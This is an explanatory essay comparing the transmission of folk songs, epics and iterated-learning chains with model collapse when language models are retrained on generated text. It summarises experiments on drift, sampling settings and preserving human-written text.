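Fresh data can't remove systematic errors either. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) studies image generators that receive new real data in every round. Truncation, one source of error, is enough alone to move them progressively further from the real data.

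### Learning from several teachers

Even without a written copy, a learner who has heard a song from several people can use one version to fill the gaps in another. In the 1920s the folklorist Walter Anderson proposed a similar "law of self-correction" for folktales, arguing that tales stay stable because storytellers usually hear them many times and from more than one person. Albert Wesselski, a critic of Anderson, replied that retelling degrades tales and that books had kept them stable. This objection has some force for English songs too, because so much cheap print was in circulation.

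Magnus Enquist and colleagues argued for the importance of several teachers with mathematical models in *One cultural parent makes no culture* (2010). A simple example shows the idea. Suppose a learner has an 80 per cent chance of picking up a song from a teacher who knows it. If everyone has one teacher, the share of people who know the song falls to 80 per cent of its previous value in each generation, and after ten generations it is down to 11 per cent. If everyone has two teachers and can learn from either, the share p in one generation leads to a share in the next of

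1 − (1 − 0.8p)²

This settles at about 94 per cent. A learner now misses the song only if both chances fail, although copying is no more accurate than before.

The example works because a person can add a song to the ones they already know. But a singer usually settles on one version of a verse. If learners compare three teachers and adopt the version that most of them sing, a version with a 10 per cent share falls to 2.8 per cent in one generation and 0.2 per cent in the next. A verse that only one teacher sings looks like a mistake to a learner who compares versions. Self-correction can therefore keep a tale or song alive while removing its rare variants.

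Having several teachers also doesn't help much if they have learned only from one another. In simulations for *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, models in a closed loop collapsed when they had no stable source outside it.

### Eight models and a dominant supplier

Language models increasingly have several teachers too, since text on the web comes from many models. But a few companies dominate the market, and one company's models might write most of the generated text that later models learn from. Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, tested whether this would make other models write more like that company's.

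The researchers used eight open models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, from six organisations. In each of five generations, every model continued short openings taken from human texts. The researchers mixed the results into a pool of 2,100 texts and trained a fresh copy of each model on the whole pool. In the baseline runs, each model wrote an equal share of the pool. In other runs, a model called Phi-2 wrote 28, 50 or 90 per cent of it. They chose Phi-2 because its writing differed most from the others', which would make any pull towards it easy to see.

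With equal shares, all eight models changed in the same direction. Common function words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words. Sentences often turned into chains of loosely related words, though the models didn't start repeating themselves.

Liu and Han call any such change "drift". In the terms used for songs, this change is mainly transmission bias. They traced it to the text-generation settings, which penalised words that had already appeared in a passage. Writers repeat function words most, so the penalties affected those words most. When Liu and Han removed the penalties, function words became more common over the generations instead, and the models began to repeat themselves.

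To measure Phi-2's influence, the researchers converted the texts into lists of numbers and traced each model's route over the five generations. One group of models can differ from another because it is further behind on the same route or because it has left that route. After allowing for the difference between two baseline runs, delay accounted for 72 and 64 per cent of the two effects measured when Phi-2 wrote 90 per cent of the pool, and for 54 and 57 per cent when it wrote half. The table shows how far each group had fallen behind the baseline.

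| Dominant model and its share | Generations behind, first run | Generations behind, second run |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, 28% | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Phi-2, 50% | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Phi-2, 90% | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| SmolLM2, 50% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 50% | at least 0.2 ahead | at least 0.2 ahead |

Changing Phi-2's share of the training text never brought the other models closer to its style than equal shares did. Liu and Han attribute this to Phi-2 changing slowly when it trained mostly on its own writing, so that it kept adding text from an early stage of the drift to the pool and slowed the other models too. Qwen3 and the models that learned from it did not slow down in the same way. A conservative singer with many pupils might similarly slow change in a village's songs.

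The researchers also added human text to the runs in which Phi-2 had been writing half of the pool. The models changed 20 per cent less over five generations when a quarter of the pool was human text, and 42 per cent less when half of it was. They still moved along the same route, as one would expect if human text slows a shared bias without removing its cause.

These results may not carry over to commercial models. Liu and Han started every generation from a fresh copy of each model, so a supplier's influence could not build up inside the models, as it might if training continued from one generation to the next. They also tested only three dominant models, and a second method of converting text into numbers gave weaker evidence that Phi-2 changed the direction.

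### When there is nobody left to learn from

A song's survival depends on how each person learns it and on how many people know it, because a song that many people sing rarely disappears by chance.

In 2022, Sally Street, Tuomas Eerola and Jeremy Kendal studied how popularity affects Irish tunes on thesession.org. Tunes played by more musicians had more versions, and these covered a wider range of complexity. But popular tunes tended to be moderately complex, and the range was narrower than the number of versions would suggest. The researchers attribute this to a widespread preference for moderate complexity. A large community can therefore produce many versions of a tune while very simple and very elaborate ones remain uncommon.

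Small populations can lose whole practices. Manvir Singh and Kim Hill reported in 2025 that the Northern Aché, former hunter-gatherers in Paraguay, do not dance and do not sing to their infants, though adults do sing on their own. Singh and Hill argue that the Aché lost both practices, probably when their population shrank or when they moved to settlements.

Something similar is happening to the regent honeyeater, an endangered Australian songbird. Young males normally learn their song from older ones, but the birds are now so rare and scattered that many find no tutor. Ross Crates and colleagues reported in 2021 that some males sang the songs of other species instead. Males with unusual songs also appeared to have more trouble attracting a mate.

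Neither case looks much like gradual model collapse, in which each generation of models has plenty of text to learn from but the text becomes narrower or stranger as copying continues. A honeyeater without a tutor has nothing to copy, so it makes no difference how accurately it could have learned. The Aché stopped singing lullabies, and as far as anyone knows, the lullabies had not been getting worse before that.

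Chance can also remove a rare word from a corpus in a single step, but an entire practice normally has many teachers, so only a very small population or a major disruption would remove them all. The closest equivalent for language models may be a dialect with so little written text that a new corpus leaves it out. Later models wouldn't write the dialect at all unless somebody had kept the old texts and put them back in the corpus.

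### Giving human text more weight

A pool of old and new text is most useful if developers can tell which texts people wrote. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) tried to preserve human-written text in an unlabelled corpus.

They first measured how much damage different ways of generating text cause. They retrained two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on Wikipedia articles and then for nine generations on the models' own continuations of those articles. With beam search, the method used in the best-known collapse experiment, GPT-2's perplexity on real text rose from 29 to 78 and SmolLM2's from 13 to 89. When they instead sampled each token from the model's own probabilities, SmolLM2's perplexity rose only from 13.4 to 14.8, and its wording stayed about as varied as human text. This supports the view that beam search caused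 much of the damage in the earlier experiment. But even with sampling, GPT-2's perplexity doubled and its text became very unlike human writing.

Drayson and colleagues trained a detector, a small program that estimates how likely it is that a human wrote a text. Such programs tend to be overconfident, so the researchers adjusted its estimates to better match the true odds. They then drew a new training set from the mixed corpus, favouring texts the detector rated as probably human.

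Suppose half the texts in a corpus are human, and the detector gives an average score of 0.9 to human texts and 0.1 to generated ones. If a program draws texts in proportion to their scores, about 90 per cent of the new training set will be human. The program doesn't have to classify each text as human or generated, so a human text with a low score still has some chance of being included.

This resampling prevented collapse in both models, and it improved performance when the corpus contained enough human text. Unlike a quality filter, it favours texts for their origin. It could still lose some human material, since a detector may give low scores to human writing that resembles a model's.

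*AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) describes a training method that doesn't depend on knowing who wrote a text. Researchers changed the training penalty to give less weight to tokens that a model already predicts with great confidence, so that more of the training goes into less predictable ones. The method delays collapse but doesn't prevent it. In the researchers' experiments, models tolerated more than 2.3 times as high a proportion of generated text before they showed signs of collapse.

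Developers may also want to check whether a whole corpus contains generated text before they train on it. Earlier studies of collapse offered no procedure for this, but *SynthSentry* (2026) proposes one. It focuses mainly on the tail, because generated text tends to lose the rarest items instead of making everything slightly less common. A shortage of rare words can therefore help to show that models wrote part of a corpus.

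## Where do learners' own biases take songs and texts?

Songs and texts gradually move towards what their learners find easiest to learn. In an idealised chain of learners, they end up reflecting only the learners' biases, whatever material the chain began with. Text passed through chains of language models also moves steadily in particular directions, but part of this movement may come from the settings developers use to generate text.

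Learners' biases shape real song in zebra finches. A male raised alone, with no adult to copy, sings an abnormal song. In 2009, Olga Fehér and colleagues let young birds learn from such males, and then let other young birds learn from those pupils. The pupils copied imperfectly, and within three or four generations the songs resembled those of wild finches, though no bird in the chain had heard a wild song. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists this among the influential experiments on iterated learning.

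In iterated learning, each learner observes some data, infers a rule that could have produced them, and uses the rule to produce data for the next learner. Under the random copying of the Wright–Fisher model, learners only repeat what they have heard. A singer who has heard three verses of a ballad can make up a fourth by following the pattern, and the new verse will reflect the singer's assumptions about ballads.

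### Why the starting point stops mattering

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain leads if the learners reason by Bayes' rule:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

Here h is a possible rule and d is the data. The prior, P(h), is the probability a learner gives the rule before seeing any data. P(d | h) is the chance that someone using the rule would produce these data, and P(d) is that chance averaged over all the rules, weighted by the prior. The posterior, P(h | d), is the rule's probability after the learner has seen the data.

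Suppose that every learner has the same prior and is a sampler, choosing each rule with a chance equal to its posterior. Suppose also that the current teacher uses each rule h with a chance of exactly P(h). The teacher then produces data d with a chance of P(d), so the chance that the next learner ends up with rule h is

Σ P(h | d) × P(d) = Σ P(d | h) × P(h) = P(h)

where the sums run over all possible data. The first step is Bayes' rule multiplied through by P(d). The second holds because the chances of all the data a rule could produce add up to one. So once the rules follow the prior, they go on following it.

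The chain also reaches that state from any starting point, as long as some series of misunderstandings can lead from any rule to any other. Intuitively, this is because the prior acts on every learner, while the first teacher's data enter the chain only once.

Griffiths and Kalish illustrate this with two languages that each have a single word, "Gavagai!", which speakers say when they see some objects and not others. Suppose the languages agree about half of the objects, speakers make a mistake 5 per cent of the time, and each learner sees how the teacher responds to one object. The prior gives the first language a 60 per cent chance. The next learner has a 76 per cent chance of acquiring the first language if the chain starts with a speaker of it, and a 36 per cent chance if the chain starts with a speaker of the other. By the fifth learner these chances are 60.4 and 59.4 per cent, so the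 starting language hardly matters.

Even after this chain settles on the prior, learners keep switching between the languages, and over many generations they speak the first about 60 per cent of the time. A chain of samplers can therefore preserve a rare variant indefinitely, as long as the prior gives it some probability. Learners who always choose the most probable rule can instead exaggerate a slight preference.

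The amount of data each learner sees affects how quickly samplers reach the prior but not where they end up. This seems to contradict earlier simulations, in which languages became systematic because learners saw only a small part of them. Both results can be correct, because the simulated learners were not all samplers. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* counts the effect of the amount of data in those simulations as a reason to doubt the sceptical view that culture merely reveals biases learners already have.

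Griffiths and Kalish use "prior" to cover everything that makes a rule easier or harder to adopt, including limited memory and experience in other areas, so a prior needn't be innate. A singer's prior would include the other songs the singer knows.

The proof also assumes one teacher per learner. If learners hear several people but assume that everyone is using the same language, the outcome can depend on which languages were common at the start as well as on the prior. This matters for language models because their training text comes from many writers.

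People in experiments behave roughly as the theory predicts. Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007), in *Iterated Learning*, had participants learn from examples how one quantity depended on another, then used each participant's answers as the examples for the next. The answers tended towards a straight rising line over successive participants, even when the original relationship was quite different. Random tunes became arched melodies with small intervals when people passed them on by singing.

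### Drift and bias in one formula

In *Words as alleles* (2010), Reali and Griffiths showed that a single model can contain both drift, which comes from chance in copying, and transmission bias, which comes from the learner. They proved that transmission through a certain kind of Bayesian learner is equivalent to the Wright–Fisher model with mutation, where a copied variant is occasionally replaced by another.

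Suppose a learner hears a word or verse N times, in k different versions, and estimates how common each version is. The prior acts as though the learner had also heard w imaginary performances, divided equally among the versions. If nᵥ of the N real performances used version v, the learner's estimate of its share is

(nᵥ + w/k) / (N + w)

The learner then gives N performances of their own, choosing a version each time with these estimated probabilities. The same estimate can be written as

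(1 − μ) × nᵥ/N + μ × 1/k, where μ = w / (N + w)

In this form, the learner copies a random earlier performance with probability 1 − μ and otherwise picks one of the k versions at random. The prior therefore acts as mutation, and the limited number of performances causes drift.

Suppose a singer hears a line 20 times, 15 about a sailor and five about a soldier, and w is 2. The singer estimates the soldier's share as 6/22, or 27 per cent, instead of the 25 per cent heard, and the mutation rate is 9 per cent.

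With two versions and a large N, the chance that two randomly chosen performances match eventually averages

(1 + w) / (1 + 2w)

N drops out of the formula because hearing more performances weakens drift and the prior's influence in the same proportion. The same thing happens in the coin-flipping example of Jangjoo and colleagues. Here the prior supplies w extra flips per round, but they come from the learner's expectations rather than a real coin.

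Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, found that people in such chains make inconsistent naming consistent, and that a weak bias in each person can have a strong effect over generations. Guo and colleagues take a prior from that work, equivalent to a w of about 0.06. With this value, the formula gives a 95 per cent chance that two performances match.

A learner with such a small w hardly changes the proportions they hear. Someone who hears one version in seven performances out of ten will estimate its share at 69.9 per cent. Usage becomes consistent mainly through drift, and the prior is too weak to bring back the version that is disappearing.

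A prior can also favour one version by dividing the imaginary performances unequally. A version's average share then moves towards its share of the imaginary performances, closing a fraction μ of the remaining gap in each generation. With one imaginary performance, μ is about 9 per cent if there are ten real performances but only 0.1 per cent if there are a thousand, so a weak bias would then take hundreds of generations to make much difference.

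Blythe (2011), in *Neutral evolution*, cautions that the exact match with the Wright–Fisher model requires a learner who has a particular type of prior, averages over the possible shares instead of picking one, and learns from a single teacher in one batch. Blythe thinks other combinations of assumptions may give similar results, but notes that nobody had established this. Crutchfield and Whalen (2010), in *Structural Drift*, extended drift to learners who infer a structured model from their teacher's output and pass on samples from it.

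### Learners who can also check the world

Many learners also have evidence that doesn't come from the previous learner. A toolmaker can test a tool, and a developer can add new human writing to a corpus. Whether such evidence accumulates until everyone knows the truth depends on what the learners pass on.

Beppu and Griffiths (2009), in *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet*, compared two kinds of chain, mathematically and in experiments with people. In one, each learner received a mixture of real examples and examples the previous learner had produced, without knowing which were which. Even late in the chain, learners did no better than someone who had seen only one learner's share of real examples. In the other, learners passed on their full beliefs, including how plausible they found each possible answer, and the chain eventually reached the correct answer.

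Passing on full beliefs helps because evidence accumulates from one learner to the next. Suppose the prior odds are ten to one against the true rule, and each learner's own evidence doubles the odds in its favour. A lone learner ends up with odds of five to one against. If each learner starts from the previous one's beliefs, the odds favour the true rule after four learners and reach about a hundred to one in its favour after ten.

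Most real teaching falls between these extremes. In *Cultural Evolution with Sparse Testimony*, Whalen, Maurits and colleagues (2014) recruited 927 people for an online experiment about which of eight blocks were "blickets", an invented category. A machine usually lit up for blickets and stayed dark for the other blocks. Each participant saw the machine test two, four or six blocks, and saw how the previous participant had sorted all eight.

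Accuracy improved over the first few generations, then levelled off in most conditions. More errors remained when the categories were harder or there were fewer tests. Each new participant could see the previous participant's answers but not how sure that person had been of each one, so a lucky guess looked the same as a well-supported conclusion.

A corpus that mixes human and generated text without labelling which is which resembles Beppu and Griffiths's first kind of chain. Their result suggests that generated text won't make up for a shortage of human text, no matter how many rounds of training follow.

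### Do chains of models reveal their priors?

Some chains of neural networks amplify small biases, even though the networks don't explicitly use Bayes' rule. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes an experiment by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik with 300 generations of ten small networks. The networks learned the meanings of quantifiers, which are words or phrases such as "some" and "at least three".

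The quantifier "at least three" is monotone, unlike "an even number of", because once it is true of a group, adding members never makes it false. Networks learn monotone quantifiers slightly more easily than others, and after many generations the chains had produced them from random starting meanings. Most simple quantifiers in human languages are also monotone, and a small learning bias may help explain why.

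Researchers can run a chain with a large language model without retraining it. They give the model an example in a prompt (its input text) and use its answer to produce the next prompt. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used such chains to study models' prior assumptions about proportions, causes and everyday quantities. In a chain about proportions, for example, the model estimates a proportion from some data, a program generates new data from the estimate, and the model estimates again. *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (2022) applied the same idea to BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, to look for oddities that ordinary tests might miss.

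These chains reveal a model's prior only if the model samples answers in proportion to their probabilities. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines when models do this and when they keep giving the same answer. If a model keeps giving the same answer, the chain may settle on something other than the prior. Zhu and Griffiths also warn that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners, and that ignoring the difference can turn iterated learning into model collapse.

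In 2024, Yi Ren and colleagues applied the theory to repeated self-training in *Bias amplification in language model evolution*. They argued that if a model's learning from its prompt approximates Bayesian inference, Griffiths and Kalish's proof applies and each round strengthens the model's existing biases. Their experiments changed the text in the model's prompt without updating its parameters.

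Even if the argument is right, a trained model's prior reflects a great deal of human writing, so moving towards it could mean moving back towards ordinary English. Whether this leads to collapse depends on what the prior favours and how faithfully the software samples from it.

### Ten generations of two language models

Guo and colleagues tested the theory by retraining two language models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, in every generation. Each has about seven billion parameters. The chains lasted ten generations and began with 50,000 passages of human text. Each model then continued short prompts to produce 50,000 passages for training the next. They ran every version of the experiment five times.

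Each generation started from a fresh copy of the original model, and only text passed from one generation to the next. Every learner therefore began with the same biases, as the proof requires.

The main prediction was about systematic structure, the degree to which sentences with similar meanings have similar forms. For example, "Ann sent a letter to Tom" and "The baker sold a loaf to the nurse" describe similar events and have the same grammatical pattern. A program measured how much the sentences in many pairs differed in meaning and in form, then calculated the correlation between the two differences.

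According to the theory, learners first make a language more systematic, because systematic patterns are easier to learn. If nobody needs to communicate with it, they then keep simplifying it until it can no longer express distinct meanings. Guo and colleagues therefore expected the score to rise and then fall. They expected the score to stay high if a filter kept only passages that communicated well, but not if the filter kept passages at random.

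The table gives the LLaMA-2 results. The second row is accuracy on a test of understanding new combinations of familiar words and structures.

| Measure | Human text at the start | Generation 3, no filter | Generation 10, no filter | Generation 10, random filter | Generation 10, quality filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic structure | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Test of new combinations | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
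| Share of regular verb forms | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

Without a filter, the structure score rose and then fell as predicted. The quality filter kept it high, and the random filter made almost no difference. Mistral's score followed the same pattern, rising from 0.41 to 0.48 and then falling to 0.34 without a filter, and staying at 0.47 with the quality filter.

Irregular verb forms became 42.7 per cent less common in English. The rarer ones disappeared first. "Wringed" replaced "wrung" by the third generation, while "went" generally lasted until the tenth. Regular forms also became more common in German, and Turkish word endings became more regular.

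Rare sentence patterns declined more than common ones. Guo and colleagues tracked 50 sentence patterns, which linguists call constructions, and measured the entropy, or variety, within each frequency group. By the tenth generation, the rarest quarter had kept 32 per cent of its original entropy, while the most common quarter had kept 88 per cent. Rhetorical questions were among the first to decline, followed by sentences such as "It was Tom who called". Passives and comparatives lasted longer, and simple subject-verb-object sentences lasted longest.

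### Is it the models' bias or the settings?

Rare constructions would decline first under almost any explanation, because drift is stronger in rarer forms, as Ventura, Plotkin and Roberts (2022) note. So the order of loss is weak evidence for a learning bias.

The size of the loss is more informative. If one passage in a hundred contains a rhetorical question, each generation has 500 such passages, and drift would typically change that frequency by only about 14 per cent of its value over ten generations. Drift alone therefore seems unlikely to have removed two-thirds of the variety among the rarest constructions. It also seems unlikely to explain the verbs. After ten generations, the share of regular forms was between 0.85 and 0.89 in all five runs, whereas drift would have scattered the runs, with some becoming less regular.

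Some transmission bias must therefore have affected the result, but it may not have come from learning. The low temperature and the discarding of unlikely tokens both make a model produce rare forms less often. When Guo and colleagues varied the temperature, the share of regular verb forms in the tenth generation was 0.92 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.87 at 0.8 and 0.81 at 1.0. A temperature of 1.0 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so temperature can't explain the whole rise from 0.62. But the rest of the rise could still come from discarding unlikely tokens, unless the software stopped doing so in the run at 1.0.

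Guo and colleagues reply that their theory predicts the shape of the losses as well as the order. They found that survival rose in a straight line with the logarithm of a construction's frequency, at a rate close to the one in earlier work on human language. However, pure drift can produce a similar shape, so the shape doesn't identify the cause. The formula of Suresh and colleagues gives a word a 29, 50, 75 or 94 per cent chance of surviving ten generations if it starts with two, four, eight or sixteen copies. Each doubling adds roughly the same amount, which makes a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale.

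They also suggest that models lose constructions that depend on a conversation's context sooner than purely grammatical ones. But constructions that were more common in the original text tended to survive longer, with a correlation of 0.73. Rhetorical questions are rarer than simple statements, so rarity alone may explain their early decline.

The interpretation of Zipf's law is more doubtful. This law says that a word's frequency f depends on its rank r in a list running from the most common word to the least common:

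f(r) = C / r^z

where C is a constant. In the unfiltered LLaMA-2 chain, the exponent z fell from 1.07 to 0.82, and Guo and colleagues took this as a sign that the distribution was narrowing. A lower exponent normally means a flatter distribution, in which common words dominate less. With an exponent of 1.07, the most common word appears about 12 times as often as the tenth. With an exponent of 0.82, it appears only 6.6 times as often.

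Their count of distinct words halved from 28,412 to 14,209, which is much better evidence that rare words disappeared. Both findings can be true if words in the middle of the list gained the share that rare words lost. But a temperature below one would make a simple word-counting model's distribution steeper, so the falling exponent still needs an explanation.

Starting each generation from a fresh base model gives every learner the same prior, but it also brings human writing back into every generation, because the base model learned from a vast amount of it. A chain of models each trained from scratch on generated text might lose more.

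It also raises a problem for the claim that the chains were converging on the models' prior. The original LLaMA-2 writes mostly ordinary English and would rarely produce "goed" or "beed", yet both appeared in the tenth generation. If the prior is what a model would write before seeing the new text, the chain did not converge on it. Guo and colleagues could answer that the relevant prior is a preference for simple patterns during training. They would then need to measure that preference separately from the outcome it is supposed to explain.

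The strongest evidence for their theory is that systematic structure rises and then falls, which they say ordinary accounts of collapse can't predict. The rise could instead come from early generations cleaning up inconsistent human text. To test this, they began another chain with text from an artificial grammar that had no irregular forms. The score still rose from 0.52 to 0.54 before falling to 0.33, but a rise of 0.02 is weak support for their argument. Other measures also change direction during collapse, as Schaeffer and colleagues found for prediction error in the Wikipedia experiment.

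The difference between the filters is more convincing, because both discarded the same amount of text. The result was almost the same when a model from a different family did the grading, so it wasn't simply due to the grader giving higher scores to writing like its own. But the grader never communicated with the writer, so the experiment shows that selecting passages by quality preserves structure, but doesn't show that communication has the same effect.

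### Models playing the telephone game

In the game of telephone, players whisper a message from one to the next. Several researchers have run a version in which each answer from a language model becomes the next prompt. As in Zhu and Griffiths's chains, nobody retrains the models, so any consistent change comes from biases they already have or from the instructions and settings.

In 2023, Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield gave ChatGPT stories from earlier experiments in which each person retold the previous person's version. The model tended to keep the same kinds of detail that people do, including threats, negative events, social information and details that fit gender stereotypes. It probably learned these biases from human writing, which is full of what people find worth repeating.

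Jérémy Perez and colleagues later compared several models in longer chains, measuring how positive, toxic, long and difficult to read the texts were. Texts that started out different often became more alike. The models' biases generally had a stronger effect when the instructions left more freedom, as when a model was asked to continue a text or take inspiration from it rather than only rephrase it. The strength and direction of the effect also varied with the model and the property measured.

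Arend Hintze and colleagues built a similar loop from two models. One drew a picture from a description, the other described the picture, and the new description became the next prompt. The loops began with many different scenes but drifted towards a few stock images, such as lighthouses in storms, grand interiors and city streets at night. These are familiar subjects in photography and illustration, so the models may have returned to what was common in their training data. But each description also left out much of the picture, so the image model had to fill in the missing details.

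## Do singers memorise while models optimise?

Some singers memorise their songs, and others recompose them at every performance. Language models likewise memorise some passages and extract general patterns from the rest. Training optimises a model, but a well-fitted model needn't shift text in any particular direction. Much of the shift comes after training, from the way software picks words as it generates text.

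### Epics with no original

The epic singers whom Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded in Yugoslavia in the 1930s sang ten to twenty lines a minute, in songs that could run to thousands of lines. They could not read, and they had not memorised the songs.

Lord's explanation, the oral-formulaic theory, is that the singers composed as they sang, using formulas and themes. A formula is a phrase that expresses a common idea and fits the metre. A singer who knew a phrase about the town of Prilip could substitute *u Travniku* ("in Travnik") or *u Stambolu* ("in Istanbul"), because the names have the right number of syllables. A theme is a stock scene, such as the gathering of an army, in which a chieftain writes to other chieftains and their men arrive one group after another.

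The singers believed they repeated songs faithfully. In a passage that Varshney reproduces, Lord discusses a singer, Zogić, who had learned a song from another, Makić. The two recorded versions tell the same story in different words, yet Zogić considered his the same "word for word and line for line". Lord didn't think he was lying, because singers who couldn't read had no clear idea of a word or a line and used the expression to mean "very like".

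Lord concluded that one can't properly call a performance a variant, since "there is no original to be varied". The mathematics of drift and selection doesn't require an original, only units that people copy. In epics, these units are the formulas and themes. Bohlman, in *The Study of Folk Music in the Modern World*, describes the formulas as very stable and the performances built from them as highly variable.

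Rare phrases are probably easily lost when singers recompose songs. Lord noticed that a singer who had found a good phrase for a particular purpose used it again and again, a habit he called thrift. The singer then has little use for a second phrase with the same meaning and metre, so pupils seldom hear it.

### Ballads and the Vedas

Ballad singers kept closer to a text. Bohlman explains that singing songs in stanzas depends on memorising whole lines, which rhythm, rhyme and melody make easier. People who try to recall the words of a favourite song without its tune usually remember only some of them.

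The psychologist David Rubin argued in *Memory in Oral Traditions* (1995) that sense, rhythm and rhyme each narrow the choice of words, and together may leave only one. Suppose a singer has forgotten the end of the line "He's mounted on his milk-white …". To fit the sense and metre, the missing word must name something to ride and have one syllable. If it must also rhyme with "speed" in an earlier line, the singer can work out "steed" without remembering it separately. "Milk-white" is less constrained, and could become "coal-black" without spoiling the verse.

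Even a memorised song can change in a consistent direction. Bohlman notes that singers sometimes replace a phrase with a more memorable one, so that a tune with four different phrases (ABCD) ends by repeating its first (ABCA).

Reciters of the Vedas, the oldest Hindu scriptures, come closest to pure memorisation. They learn the text syllable by syllable, including the pitch of each syllable, and then practise the words in fixed rearrangements. In one, they recite overlapping pairs of words, the first and second, then the second and third, and so on. In another, they say each pair forwards, backwards and forwards again. If a reciter drops or swaps a word in the ordinary version, it no longer agrees with the rearranged ones. These checks protect a word that occurs once in the scriptures as well as one that occurs hundreds of times.

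### Do singers optimise too?

Varshney describes formulas as "heuristic solutions to constrained optimization problems", a view on which Lord's singers optimise more than they memorise. The singer must immediately find a phrase that has the right meaning, sounds fluent and fits the metre. A formula is a phrase somebody has already found that meets these requirements well enough.

But singers solve a different problem from training. A singer looks for a phrase to fill one line, while training adjusts a model's parameters to predict a whole corpus. Varshney compares the singer's search with text generation rather than with training, and points out that software produces repetition like Homer's if it always picks the most likely token. An epic singer, though, repeats a phrase because it fits the metre, while the software repeats one because it is still the most likely continuation.

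A formula can also outlast its purpose. Lord gives the example of "drunken tavern", which singers came to use to mean just "tavern". Varshney conjectures that something similar could happen when one model writes under a constraint, such as a strict style guide, and a later model trains on the results without that constraint. The later model may repeat stock phrases that no longer serve a purpose. Varshney offers no experiment to test this.

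Henry Farrell thinks a model resembles the tradition rather than the singer, and he applies Lord's idea of thrift to training. In *Large Language Models As The Tales That Are Sung*, he argues that models compress an enormous amount of text in a way that favours common patterns over rare ones. If so, training puts rare material at a disadvantage before the model has written anything.

### Memorising is one way to optimise

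Optimising can lead a model to memorise its corpus, because memorising is one way to lower the average training penalty, −log p. If every passage has a unique beginning, a model that has memorised them all can give each later token a probability of one, which reduces the penalty on those tokens to zero.

Developers also want models to predict text outside their training data, which requires learning general patterns. Varshney cites research that found models mostly generalise but memorise some facts. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported in 2022 that models were more likely to reproduce a passage word for word if it appeared many times in the training data, and that larger models reproduced more.

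Generalising is risky for rare items. Suppose a model's general knowledge of English has the same effect as adding one regular past tense to the examples it has seen of each verb. If it has seen an irregular verb 4,000 times, always in its irregular form, it will give that form a probability of 4,000/4,001, or 99.98 per cent. If it has seen the verb only four times, the probability is 4/5, so a fifth of the past tenses it writes for that verb will be regular. A model that had only memorised its corpus would avoid these errors, but it could not form the past tense of a new verb.

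In *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths simulated chains of learners in which some meanings came up more often than others. The more common a meaning was, the more often the resulting languages had an irregular form for it. This may help explain why the ten most common English verbs are all irregular in the past tense.

Models have a similar problem with rare facts. Varshney cites Kalai and Vempala, who argue that a model can barely distinguish a fact that appears only once in its training data from an invented one. They use the share of facts that appear only once to estimate how often a model will make things up.

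Memorisation doesn't protect all rare words equally. If models mostly memorise passages that appear many times, a rare word in a famous poem is much more likely to survive than one on a single obscure web page. The model also has to write the passage before a successor can learn it, and a model that could complete a rare verse might never receive a prompt that leads to it.

### When the pushes cancel out

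If a model fits its corpus perfectly and the software samples text from exactly the probabilities the model gives, training the next model on that text adds no change in any particular direction.

To see why, take a model that uses phrase A 60 per cent of the time and phrase B 40 per cent. Each A in the training text pushes the model further towards A, with a strength of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Each B pushes the other way, with a strength of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, because a less expected phrase has a larger effect. The average push is

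0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0

The same is true for any number of possible texts y. If ∇ stands for the effect of a small change in the model's parameters, the average push is

Σ p(y) × ∇ log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to one. Drift remains, since a real sample might contain 62 As and 38 Bs.

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, tested this with Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, the model answered 3,000 trivia questions and then trained on its own answers. The standard version discarded the least likely tokens and went through each answer twice in training. The table shows the average share of entropy, or variety, that the model's answers kept from one round to the next.

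| Tokens the software could choose | Passes through each answer | Entropy kept per round |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest only | Two | 79.5% |
| All | Two | 85.6% |
| Likeliest only | One | 94.4% |
| All | One | 100.3% |

With both shortcuts removed, the entropy stayed flat, as expected from the argument. The second pass matters because the first has already moved the model towards the answer, so the answer is no longer a fair sample of what the model would write. The second pass then moves the model further the same way. To check that the effect wasn't just due to more training, the researchers ran two passes through half of the answers. That kept 88.1 per cent of the entropy per round, less than one pass through all of the answers kept.

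The last row comes from a single run. Even in that run, the model changed in another way, becoming less confident on a multiple-choice test. In the standard version, overall accuracy on that test fell only from 57.3 to 56.7 per cent, but accuracy on the fifth of questions where the model was most confident fell from 86.7 to 80 per cent.

### Samplers and maximisers

Chains behave very differently if learners always choose the most probable option instead of sampling in proportion to probability. Kirby's lecture slides, *Simulating Language*, give the example of a learner who thinks language A is ten times as likely as language B. A sampler would pick A ten times as often as B, while a maximiser would always pick A.

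In the earlier example from Griffiths and Kalish, two one-word languages agree about half of the objects, and speakers make mistakes 5 per cent of the time. In the long run, 60 per cent of samplers speak the first language, in line with the prior.

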